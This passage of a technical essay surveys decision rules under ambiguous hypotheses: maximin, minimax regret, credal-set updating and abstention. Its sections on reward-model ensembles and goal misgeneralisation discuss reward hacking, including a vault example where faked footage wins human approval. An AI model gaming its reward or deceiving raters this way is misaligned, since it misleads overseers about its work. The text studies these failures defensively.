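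This kind of doubt doesn't cover outcomes that all the models rule out. The divergence is infinite if the opponent gives positive probability to an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability, so no λ makes the agent wary of it. If every model of an epidemic leaves out new variants, the agent will not prepare for one. If each reading in the payoff table makes its payoffs certain, λ has no effect. Distorting probabilities also doesn't capture the worry that every account of what counts as diamond is mistaken.

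An agent can use both penalties, with λ for doubts about each model and β for doubts about the weights. It computes −λ log E_r[exp(−u/λ)] for each reading r, then puts these values into the formula for m(a) in place of u(a, r). *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) gives the example of an investor with two forecasts that agree on the chance of a normal year but disagree on how likely a boom is compared with a crash. Both penalties affect a bet on a boom, but only λ affects a bet on a normal year, because that bet has the same chance of winning under both forecasts.

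Economists often simplify this arrangement by averaging the forecasts into one and applying a single penalty. Hashidate proves that this reproduces the agent's choices if λ = β, and that no single forecast and penalty can do so otherwise. When λ = β, however, the agent treats uncertainty within a model the same as disagreement between models. It would be indifferent between red and black in Ellsberg's urn if the averaged forecast gave the two colours the same probability. It prefers the known odds only if it doubts its weights more than it doubts each model, which means β is below λ.

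### Several reward models

Developers of language models face a similar choice. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to score answers in line with those judgments, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. Every reward model overrates some answers, and training tends to steer the language model toward them, so scores can keep rising while quality falls, a problem called reward hacking. One defence is to train several reward models on the comparisons and treat their scores as alternative readings of what people want.

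Coste and colleagues (2023) tried three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) recounts these results and shows that all three rules are related to the formula for m(a), with each reward model treated as one reading. A large β gives the mean, and a β near 0 gives the lowest score. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the mean approximates m(a), and is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

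The approximation can be very inaccurate at low β. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 8 points and two give it 0. The mean is 6.4 and the variance is 10.24. At β = 5, the exact formula gives 5.1 and the approximation gives 5.4. At β = 0.5, they give 0.8 and −3.8, which is below all ten scores. The variance rule can also penalise an answer because one model gives it a high score. If nine models score an answer 0 and one scores it 10, then at β = 2 the rule gives it 1 − 9/4 = −1.25. An answer that all ten models score 0 would rank higher, though no model scores it above the first answer.

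The mathematics alone doesn't justify caution, because Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β log E[exp(u/β)], from a Bayesian calculation in which higher-reward answers are more likely to count as optimal. Under that rule, disagreement between reward models raises an answer's value. The cautious version is preferable because training selects for high scores, and an unusually high score is often a mistake.

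None of these rules helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. If each overrates an answer by 3 points, the mean, the lowest score and m(a) for any β are all 3 points too high. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found such errors in practice. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Eisenstein's team showed that ensembles often reduce reward hacking but that all members miss some of the same failures. Ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward-model training. Hahami and colleagues add that taking the lowest score could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

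Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores can't reveal a shared error, because they would be the same if the answer really were that good, so someone has to check the answer in another way. Adding reward models also helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, averaging J models reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With ρ = 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent models, and any number of them is always equivalent to fewer than 2. In the vault example, people who watched convincing faked footage would all approve of it, so reward models trained on their ratings would probably share that error.

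The 2026 results on pessimism are mixed. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtracted a penalty for unusual answers from a single reward model's scores. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and took a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. They had a small language model write many answers to each question and selected the one with the highest adjusted score. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct with 512 answers per question.

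| Test | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | **81.1%** | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | **11.9%** |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | **22.1%** |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone had peaked at 79.3% and then fallen as the number of answers grew, as is typical of reward hacking. A mixture worked best there. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% with a penalty weight of 0.8, and fell to 79.8% when the program ignored the reward model. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model was best, presumably because its high scores were so misleading. The best amount of caution therefore depended on how good the reward model was for the task. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, this penalty could catch an error that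 every reward model shares, provided the answer is unusual.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the worst case directly to language models. They divide the human comparisons into separate parts and train one language model on each. Leaving out a correction term, an answer's combined probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If two models give three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, the lowest values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The second answer becomes the most probable because both models give it a fairly high probability, although neither gives it the highest. Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for finitely many prompts and answers, and report improvements over the standard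 training method for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, found that caution in one stage of training was followed by more reward hacking in the next. They trained three copies of a language model on human comparisons, with a weak, medium or strong pull towards the original model. They then trained each copy further against the average score of three reward models, and compared that score with the copy's accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the score, relative to its starting value, exceeded accuracy. It was 31.1 for the weak pull, 43.0 for the medium and 145.8 for the strong.

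The proposed explanation is that the strong pull made the model's answers less varied, which left fewer ways to make real improvements. But the measured variety of the three copies' output was almost identical before the second stage. The score was also behind accuracy for most of the training, so the damage figures come from exceptions. With only three settings, damage would rise in step with the pull one time in six by chance. The penalty for drifting during the second stage was scaled to the pull in the first, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early caution. And this caution meant staying near a reference model, not planning for the worst of several reward models. The result is a reason to test cautious training in later stages too, but it's weak evidence against choosing by the lowest score.

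### Minimax regret

An agent without weights can use minimax regret instead of maximin. An action's regret on a reading is how much worse it does than the best available action on that reading. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. In the payoff table, the agent first works out each action's overall value if r1 is the right reading of h and if r2 is, including the contribution from k in both cases.

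| Action | Value if r1 | Value if r2 | Regret if r1 | Regret if r2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| B | 8.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.4 | **3.4** |
| C | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |

The agent chooses B, as the equal-weight agent does, but without using weights. B is 3.4 worse than C if r2 is true, while C is 4.6 worse than B if r1 is true.

Minimax regret avoids two problems with maximin. Adding 10 to every payoff under r2 made the maximin agent switch from C to B, but it leaves every regret unchanged because the best payoff under r2 also rises by 10. A designer who wants to compare two accounts of value therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero. And if every action is equally hopeless on some reading, every action has a regret of 0 on it, so that reading doesn't affect the choice. An agent that allows that nothing may count as diamond can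 still choose by the readings on which something does.

But regret depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the agent could also take an action D that yields 0 under r1, 9 under r2 and 0 under k. D would be worth 7.2 if r2 is true, which raises B's regret on r2 from 3.4 to 6.4. C's largest regret is still 4.6, and D's is 8.8. Adding D therefore makes the agent switch from B to C, even though it would not take D. Like maximin, the rule also gives an implausible reading as much weight as a plausible one. Adding a far-fetched reading on which B did more than 4.6 worse than the best action would lead the agent to drop B, unless C's largest regret rose as well.

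### Training a mouse to want cheese

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used regret to train agents whose rewards fit two goals. A simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the mouse learns to go to the corner and still skilfully goes there when the cheese is elsewhere.

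Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which seeks the highest average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training with a tolerance of 0.01 can therefore stop at this mouse, which will do badly if most later mazes have the cheese elsewhere. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible whenever the share of training mazes with the cheese away from the corner is no larger than the tolerance, but it doesn't predict which mouse training will find.

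The second theorem is about minimax regret over mazes. The mouse can see the whole maze, so an ideal policy does as well as possible in each one, and its maximum regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of this ideal has an expected regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, and therefore in any later mix of the same mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner can't be that close to the ideal, because its regret is large whenever the cheese is elsewhere within reach.

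To approximate minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program to look for mazes on which the mouse's regret was high and train the mouse on them. One method, PLR, stores such mazes and replays them. Another, ACCEL, also makes small changes to them. The experiments covered three games: the corner game, one in which the cheese usually lay on a dish, and one in which the agent needed keys to open chests and might learn to collect keys for their own sake.

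With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key games until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the two goals. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%. When the program could calculate the best possible score for each level, ACCEL did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

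Such a calculation is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. The more realistic version estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had reached on that level. In the key game, agents rarely reached a high score by chance on the levels that mattered, so the program underestimated regret on those levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The methods also had trouble when no training level distinguished the goals, unless the program could create such a level by changing an existing one, such as by moving the cheese.

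Some of the difficulty came from how the games presented information. In the dish game, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once. When the input gave each position once, all the methods, including ordinary training, were fairly reliable even when few levels distinguished the goals. So the share of levels that must distinguish the goals depends partly on how easy the wrong goal is to learn.

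Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin, by having the program look for mazes where the mouse scored lowest. In the corner game, for most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes it selected had the cheese walled off, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. Every policy scores 0 in a walled-off maze, so every policy has the same worst case, and a mouse trained there receives no reward to learn from. The maximin-trained mice performed poorly even when the cheese was in the corner. No policy could do better in a walled-off maze, so the regret there is 0, and selecting such a maze doesn't help a program that looks for high regret.

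These results depend on a reliable reward in the levels where the goals diverge. When the cheese is away from the corner, the game still rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, which rules out the other reading. The designers of the vault lack such a reward, because people who see faked footage would reward the theft. Training for low regret on those rewards would make the system better at getting approval.

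Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as undetermined in such levels. The agent would then have to consider regret over goals as well as mazes. Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the right target but loses 0.2 if it visits both the corner and the cheese. Visiting both has a regret of 0.2 whichever goal is right, while going to only one risks a regret of 1. If the mouse has time for only one, it can do no better than flip a coin, like the assistant choosing between tea and coffee.

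## How evidence changes a set of readings

An agent that averages over its readings can handle new evidence with Bayes' rule, which moves weight towards the readings that predicted the evidence well. An agent with an unweighted set has to decide which readings to keep and what to conclude from them. Some natural ways of doing this can leave it less sure no matter what it observes, or make it abandon its plans.

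### Three ways to update a set

Suppose a machine has broken down because of a fault in the pump, the valve or the wiring. The agent's hypothesis has three readings, which give these faults different probabilities (taken from *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, by Xiaoyu Cheng). An electrician then finds that the wiring is fine.

| Reading | Pump | Valve | Wiring | Probability that the wiring is fine | Pump, given that the wiring is fine |
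|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Under full Bayesian updating, the agent applies Bayes' rule to each reading and keeps them all. With mixtures of the readings included, the probability that the pump is at fault can then be anything from 0 to 1. Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the readings that gave the observation the highest probability. That leaves reading 3, so the probability is exactly 1/2.

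Cheng's rule, called relative maximum likelihood, lies between these two. Let C be the set of readings with all their mixtures, and let C* contain the members of C that gave the observation the highest probability. The agent picks a number α from 0 to 1, replaces C with

C_α = { αp + (1 − α)q : p in C*, q in C },

and applies Bayes' rule to every member of C_α. Setting α to 0 gives full Bayesian updating, and setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood. With α = 1/2, each reading moves halfway towards reading 3 before the update. Reading 2 then gives the pump 1/6 and each of the other faults 5/12, so ruling out the wiring raises the pump's probability to (1/6) / (7/12) = 2/7, or about 0.29. Reading 1 gives the pump 5/7, or about 0.71.

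The choice of rule can change what a maximin agent does. Suppose replacing the pump is worth 10 if the pump is at fault and 0 otherwise, while calling an engineer is worth 3 either way. The worst-case expected value of replacing the pump is 0 under full Bayesian updating, about 2.9 with α = 1/2, and 5 under maximum likelihood. The agent replaces the pump only if α is above about 0.53.

Maximum likelihood seems to discard readings too readily here, since reading 3 predicted the observation only slightly better than the others did, by 2/3 to 1/2. An averaging agent that started with equal weights would raise reading 3 to 0.4 and lower the other two to 0.3 each. Full Bayesian updating has the opposite fault. It ignores how well each reading predicted the data, so a reading that gave the data a probability of one in a million stays in the set and counts as much as any other.

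This can stop an agent from learning at all. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent's set contains every possible weighting of the two cases. Three heads in a row multiply the odds of the 90% coin by 729. But a probability of one in a million rises only to about 0.0007, and some weightings started even lower, so the range is still 0 to 1. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) shows that full Bayesian updating can't learn without prior information, however strong the data are. But under maximum likelihood, a single head makes the agent certain that it has the 90% coin.

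Cheng's rule does better on this example. Even with α = 0.01, the lowest probability of the 90% coin after three heads is 0.88. The same α would raise the pump's lowest probability only from 0 to 0.007, which seems right, since the electrician's finding barely distinguished between the readings. But the agent still has to choose α, which the hypothesis doesn't determine.

Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, call this failure to learn belief inertia and list it among the standard problems with credal sets. To fix it, they add sets of probabilities over the members of the original set, then sets over those, and so on. They conjecture that if these sets are as broad as possible, the highest levels converge on a uniform distribution over the original set. An agent that used this distribution would again be averaging its readings.

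### Two coins that match

Someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, p, could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees neither coin and assigns probability 1/2 to the fair coin having landed heads. Then it learns that the two coins match. Both coins land heads with probability p/2 and both land tails with probability (1 − p)/2, so they match with probability 1/2 whatever p is. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is now (p/2) / (1/2) = p, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

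If the agent had learned that the coins differ, the probability would have been 1 − p, which also ranges from 0 to 1. The range widens whatever the agent observes, which statisticians call dilation. An agent with a single probability distribution can't have this problem because, as Gong and Meng point out, if one answer would raise its probability for heads, the other would have to lower it. Neither maximum likelihood nor Cheng's rule prevents the dilation, because every value of p gave the match the same probability.

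The wide range is defensible as a description of what the agent knows. Once the agent learns that the coins match, a bet that the fair coin landed heads wins exactly when the second coin landed heads, and the agent never knew anything about the second coin. But the range causes trouble when the agent has to act. Suppose it can have either a bet that pays 10 if the fair coin landed heads or a certain 4. Before learning whether the coins match, a maximin agent values the bet at 5 and takes it. After either answer, the bet's worst-case expected value is 0, so the agent takes the 4. It would therefore pay up to 1 not to hear the answer.

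Other update rules produce different oddities. In a version of the puzzle that Gong and Meng take from Andrew Gelman, a fight between the greatest boxer and the greatest wrestler replaces the second coin. A witness reports that the fair coin and the fight agreed, meaning that the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if the wrestler won. Dempster's rule takes the largest probability that any reading gives to "the boxer won and the coin agrees", and divides it by the largest probability that any reading gives to agreement. If the readings allow every possible connection between the coin and the fight, these numbers are 1/2 and 1, so the boxer's chance is at most 1/2. The same calculation for the wrestler gives 1/2, so the boxer's chance is exactly 1/2. The agent started with no idea who would win, and after learning only that the fight agreed with a coin toss, it concludes that the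 fighters were evenly matched. Gong and Meng conclude that no automatic rule can resolve such cases, and that someone has to judge which rule's assumptions fit the problem.

### When to ignore an observation

An agent that ignored whether the coins matched would have kept the bet on heads, worth 5. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2004) prove that ignoring such information is often the best policy. Their example is a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor doesn't know which parts or by how much.

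Suppose the doctor knows that 10% of patients with these symptoms have tuberculosis, and that treating the wrong disease incurs a loss of 1. If the doctor ignores the address and treats everyone for flu, the expected loss is 0.1. If the doctor instead applies Bayes' rule to every possible relationship between address and disease, the probability of tuberculosis at any address could be anything from 0 to 1. Flipping a coin to choose the treatment then minimizes the worst-case expected loss, which is 0.5.

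The theorem covers any decision where the agent knows the probabilities of what matters (here, the disease) but knows nothing about how they depend on the observation. Always taking the action that was best before the observation then gives the smallest possible worst-case expected loss. Address and disease might be unrelated, in which case no policy that uses the address can beat the best fixed treatment, so every policy has a worst-case expected loss of at least 0.1. Treating everyone for flu achieves this minimum, because its expected loss is exactly 0.1 however address and disease are related.

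The theorem no longer applies if the doctor knows something about how address and disease are related. If at least 60% of such patients from one district have tuberculosis, treating them all for flu would usually be wrong. Grünwald and Halpern show that with partial knowledge like this, the best policy depends on what kind of adversary the agent imagines. The theorem also assumes that the harm from a wrong treatment doesn't depend on the patient's address.

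Averaging agents can have a related problem when they choose their weights for convenience. Suppose there are two districts and the doctor's prior is uniform over the possible relationships. Before seeing any cases, the doctor ignores the district. But if the first patient comes from district 1 and has tuberculosis, the probability for the next patient from district 1 rises from p to 4p/(p + 3). If p is 0.45, it becomes 0.52, and the doctor treats for tuberculosis. If district is irrelevant, this treatment is wrong 55% of the time, while treating for flu would have been wrong 45%. Grünwald and Halpern find that with small samples the uniform prior can do worse than ignoring the observation, but with more data it does almost as well in the worst case and much better in most others.

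Ignoring an observation is much milder than rejecting a hypothesis. A doctor who ignores a patient's address still believes the hypothesis that 10% of these patients have tuberculosis, and relies on it when choosing the treatment. A doctor who rejected the hypothesis because it leaves open how disease depends on address would lose the 10% figure and have to act on some rival hypothesis. The doctor who ignores addresses can also start using them once there is enough data about them.

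### Counting the branches that didn't happen

Ignoring an observation isn't a general solution, because the best action often depends on what the agent sees. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent considers two environments and has no weights for them. In COPY, it gets 1 if it names the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". There are four plans:

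| Says after tails | Says after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | **0.5** |
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees 0.5. Saying "heads" after heads would guarantee only 0.25.

Now the coin lands heads. Heads had probability 1/2 in both environments, so full Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood both keep them. Saying "heads" yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

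The agent has lost track of what it would have received if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the value of its plan in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. An infra-Bayesian agent, which already uses maximin inside each hypothesis, carries these amounts forward. After an observation o, it values an action at

V(a) = min [ P_r(o) · u(a, r) + b(r) ], taking the minimum over the readings r.

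Here P_r(o) is the probability of the observation under r, u(a, r) is the utility of action a from now on, and b(r) is the expected utility the agent's plan would have contributed in the branches that didn't happen. After heads, saying "tails" is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent says "tails" as planned. A final rescaling returns the values to a standard scale without changing their order.

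The right answer after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have said after tails. Suppose it had foolishly committed to saying "heads" after tails. Then b is 0 in COPY and still 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" now has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so "heads" is better.

The same method prevents the harm from dilation. In the two-coin example, an agent that plans to bet on heads whichever answer it gets might learn that the coins match. Keeping the bet is worth 0.5 × 10p, plus 0.5 × 10(1 − p) from the branch in which the coins differ, for a total of 5 whatever p is. Switching to the certain 4 is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10(1 − p), which falls to 2 if p is 1. So the agent keeps the bet and has no reason to pay to avoid the answer. The method would also keep the agent to its plan in the earlier example, where a maximin agent intended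 to bet on r1, learned that r2 was false, and bet on k instead. When the 8 that r2 would have contributed is included, the worst case is 8 for the bet on r1 and 2 for the bet on k.

Carrying values forward also helps explain maximum likelihood updating. Suppose the owner of the broken machine would have gained 30 if the wiring had been at fault. With this gain included, replacing the pump is worth 20, 15 and 13.3 under readings 1, 2 and 3, and calling the engineer is worth 16.5, 16.5 and 12. Reading 3 is now the worst for both actions because it gave the lowest chance of gaining the 30. The owner therefore compares the actions under reading 3 alone and replaces the pump, as maximum likelihood recommends. If the missed gain had been below 12, the owner would have called the engineer. According to *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler interpreted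 maximum likelihood in a similar way, as the disappointment of someone who has just missed the best possible result. The paper shows that this interpretation sometimes fails because the best available result is not good enough.

One objection is that a rational agent should care only about what can still happen. In a variant of REVERSE HEADS, saying "heads" after heads pays 0.1 instead of 0. Once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" guarantees at least 0.1, while saying "tails" guarantees nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent still says "tails", because the plan to say "tails" has a worst case of 0.5 and the plan to say "heads" has a worst case of 0.3. A designer who wants the best guarantee before the toss should be glad of this, but someone who first meets the agent after the toss may find it strange. As Siniscalchi's analysis implies, a maximin agent can't always satisfy both people.

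The method also requires more information than Bayes' rule, because the agent has to know its utility function and its plan for the other branches before it can update. If it discovers a possibility it had never considered, it has no earlier plan to follow for that branch.

### Learning an incomplete hypothesis from experience

Even if an update rule keeps an agent consistent, the agent may learn nothing useful, and a computer may be unable to run the rule. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies both learning and computation in a version of the slot-machine problem. At the start, an adversary picks one hypothesis, h*, from a class that the learner knows. For each arm x, h* specifies only a credal set h*(x) of possible outcome distributions. In each round the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set, and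 the learner sees an outcome drawn from it.

The value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over the set, and V* is the value of the best arm under h*. After T rounds, the learner's regret is

R = T · V* − (expected total reward).

This is a lenient standard, because it compares the learner with someone who knows h* but not what the adversary will do within it. In Aryal and colleagues' first slot-machine problem, V* was 0.4, the worst case of arm 2. An agent that always pulls arm 2 therefore has no regret, even if arm 1 pays out far more often. Low regret means that the agent gets about as much as the true hypothesis guarantees, which may be less than it could have got.

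Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient learner for a special case in which arms and outcomes are points in balls of any dimension and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. If an outcome consists of two numbers, for example, a hypothesis might fix the average of the first and leave the second free. A technical condition also keeps the solutions of the equations from only touching the edge of the ball.

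In the simpler of their two algorithms, the learner starts with a small set of pairs, each an arm and an average outcome, that it treats as possible. If an arm has no outcome in the set, the learner tries that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm whose worst outcome in the set is best. It plays the same arm for a block of rounds, and if the average result falls outside the set, it enlarges the set to include it. Evidence adds possibilities to this set, whereas in the broken machine it removed them. The learner is pessimistic about the outcomes in its set but optimistic in leaving out bad outcomes it hasn't seen. If the adversary never uses some of its freedom, the learner may never discover it, but loses nothing as a result.

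A block that forces the learner to enlarge its set can add a lot of regret, but the number of such blocks grows only logarithmically. With the best block length, regret is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The second algorithm ends a block as soon as the results are far enough from what the learner predicted, which reduces regret to order √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers regret from 10,000 to 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit the AI model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement. Both algorithms run in polynomial time, so the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the number of rounds.

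No learner can achieve regret below order √T. If the equations fix the average reward of every arm, the problem includes an ordinary linear bandit, for which researchers had already proved that limit. So allowing hypotheses with gaps doesn't make regret grow faster with time in this case.

Kosoy and Pathak prove that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), or if the equations have a more complicated form. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. The simplex case matters because the probabilities of a finite list of results form a simplex, so a designer could easily run into it.

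In these cases the difficulty comes from planning, since finding the arm with the best worst case is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard. They add that earlier work proved regret bounds for a broader class of problems, including some in which actions change the agent's situation, but didn't show that a computer could achieve those bounds efficiently.

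### How people handle ambiguous signals

In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2023) tested what people do when they don't know how informative a signal is. An urn held ten balls, either nine red and one black or the reverse, with equal probability. Participants could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from it. The experimenters measured the known chance of winning that each participant considered as good as the bet. They then described a second urn, which held the same balls as the first plus equal numbers of red and black balls, and asked again how good the bet would be if a ball drawn from the second urn were red and if it were black.

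In the control group, participants knew that the second urn contained five extra balls of each colour. By Bayes' rule, the chance of red in the first urn was then 0.66 after a red draw and 0.34 after a black one. The other group knew only that there were either no extra balls or 45 of each colour. A red draw raises the chance of red to 0.82 if there are no extra balls, but only to 0.53 if there are 45 of each colour. A cautious person betting on red might treat a red draw as weak evidence and a black draw as strong evidence, and so value the bet at 0.53 after red and 0.18 after black. These values average 0.36, whereas for someone who follows Bayes' rule they should average 0.5, the chance of red before any draw.

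Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 people and analysed 129, leaving out those whose answers suggested confusion. Half of the participants were within 2.5 percentage points of the Bayesian average with the known signal, compared with 32% with the ambiguous signal. The share whose average fell below their original value, as expected if they were cautious, rose from 20% to 32%. The ambiguity made a clear difference, but half the control group also departed from Bayes' rule, so much of the departure had other causes.

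In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) tested a problem very close to the two-coin problem. Participants valued a $20 bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then drew a ball and sent them a message about its colour, but a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the message was true. Under full Bayesian updating or maximum likelihood, either message makes the chance of winning uncertain, so people who dislike ambiguity should value the bet less after hearing it.

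Of the 89 people in the analysis, 35 had shown that they disliked ambiguity by valuing bets on an urn of known composition more than bets on an unknown one. After the message, 57% of these 35 valued the bet exactly as before, 31% valued it less and 11% valued it more. When Shishkin and Ortoleva asked what people would pay to receive or avoid such a message, about half of this group valued it at zero and 37% gave it a negative value.

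Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people either ignored a message that could only hurt them or kept to the choice they would have planned in advance. Both explanations predict an unchanged value, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. People didn't ignore every message, since 59% of the 17 participants who liked ambiguity raised their valuations. But some people may be unable to ignore a message that could only hurt them. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) describes an experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which people preferred not to receive such a message.

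## Abstaining and asking which reading is meant

An agent doesn't always have to settle on an action while its readings conflict. It may be able to rely only on what the readings have in common and leave the rest to someone else, or it can ask someone which reading is right.

In the payoff table, C beats A under both readings of h, even with the contribution from k included. B is the best action under r1 and the worst under r2. An agent that reports only what holds under both readings can therefore advise against A, but it can't choose between B and C.

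### Reporting only what all good models share

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to explain predictions. A common kind of explanation scores each input feature by how much it raised or lowered the prediction, but the scores often differ between equally good models. Laberge and colleagues report only statements true of every model in the Rashomon set, such as "this feature mattered more than that one".

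They illustrate it with five neural networks trained on simulated data with four features. In the formula behind the data, features 1 and 2 play identical roles and feature 4 does nothing. For an input where all the features had the same value, four of the networks rated feature 2 above feature 1. The fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, reversed the order. Averaging the networks gives feature 2 a score of 4.65 and feature 1 a score of 3.90, even though the formula treats them identically. All five networks rated features 1 and 2 above feature 3, so the consensus explanation includes those two comparisons and leaves features 1 and 2 unranked relative to each other. It drops feature 4 because the networks disagreed about whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

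Laberge and colleagues prove that averaging models from the set never reverses a ranking that all of them share. Consensus therefore leaves out some of what averaging would report, but doesn't contradict it. A wider tolerance admits more models, which can only remove statements from the consensus, so a wide enough tolerance leaves nothing to report.

### Declining to answer

A program can also abstain unless its models agree. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave 674 olympiad mathematics problems to four language models from different developers. The most common answer was right on 73.4% of the problems. Answering only when all four models agreed raised accuracy to 92.5% but left 46.6% of the problems unanswered.

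The most common answer would have been right on about 162 of the roughly 314 declined problems and wrong on about 152. If declining counts as zero, it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a right answer does good.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues train 101 models on random resamples of the training data and decline any case whose self-consistency is below a threshold the designer chooses. At their threshold of 0.75, at least 87 of the 101 models must agree. On a census dataset, single models were wrong 17% of the time. The ensemble was wrong on 8% of the cases it answered, and the error rate on the cases it declined was close to 40%. These figures imply that it declined roughly a quarter of the cases. On COMPAS, the same threshold would exclude almost half of the cases.

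Abstaining when models disagree can't catch mistakes they all share. If four models are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.8% of questions. In Liu's mathematical model, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises this to about 12%. Models that are all wrong may still give different answers, but they sometimes agree. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, when the four models tested all gave the same answer, it was right only 70.2% of the time.

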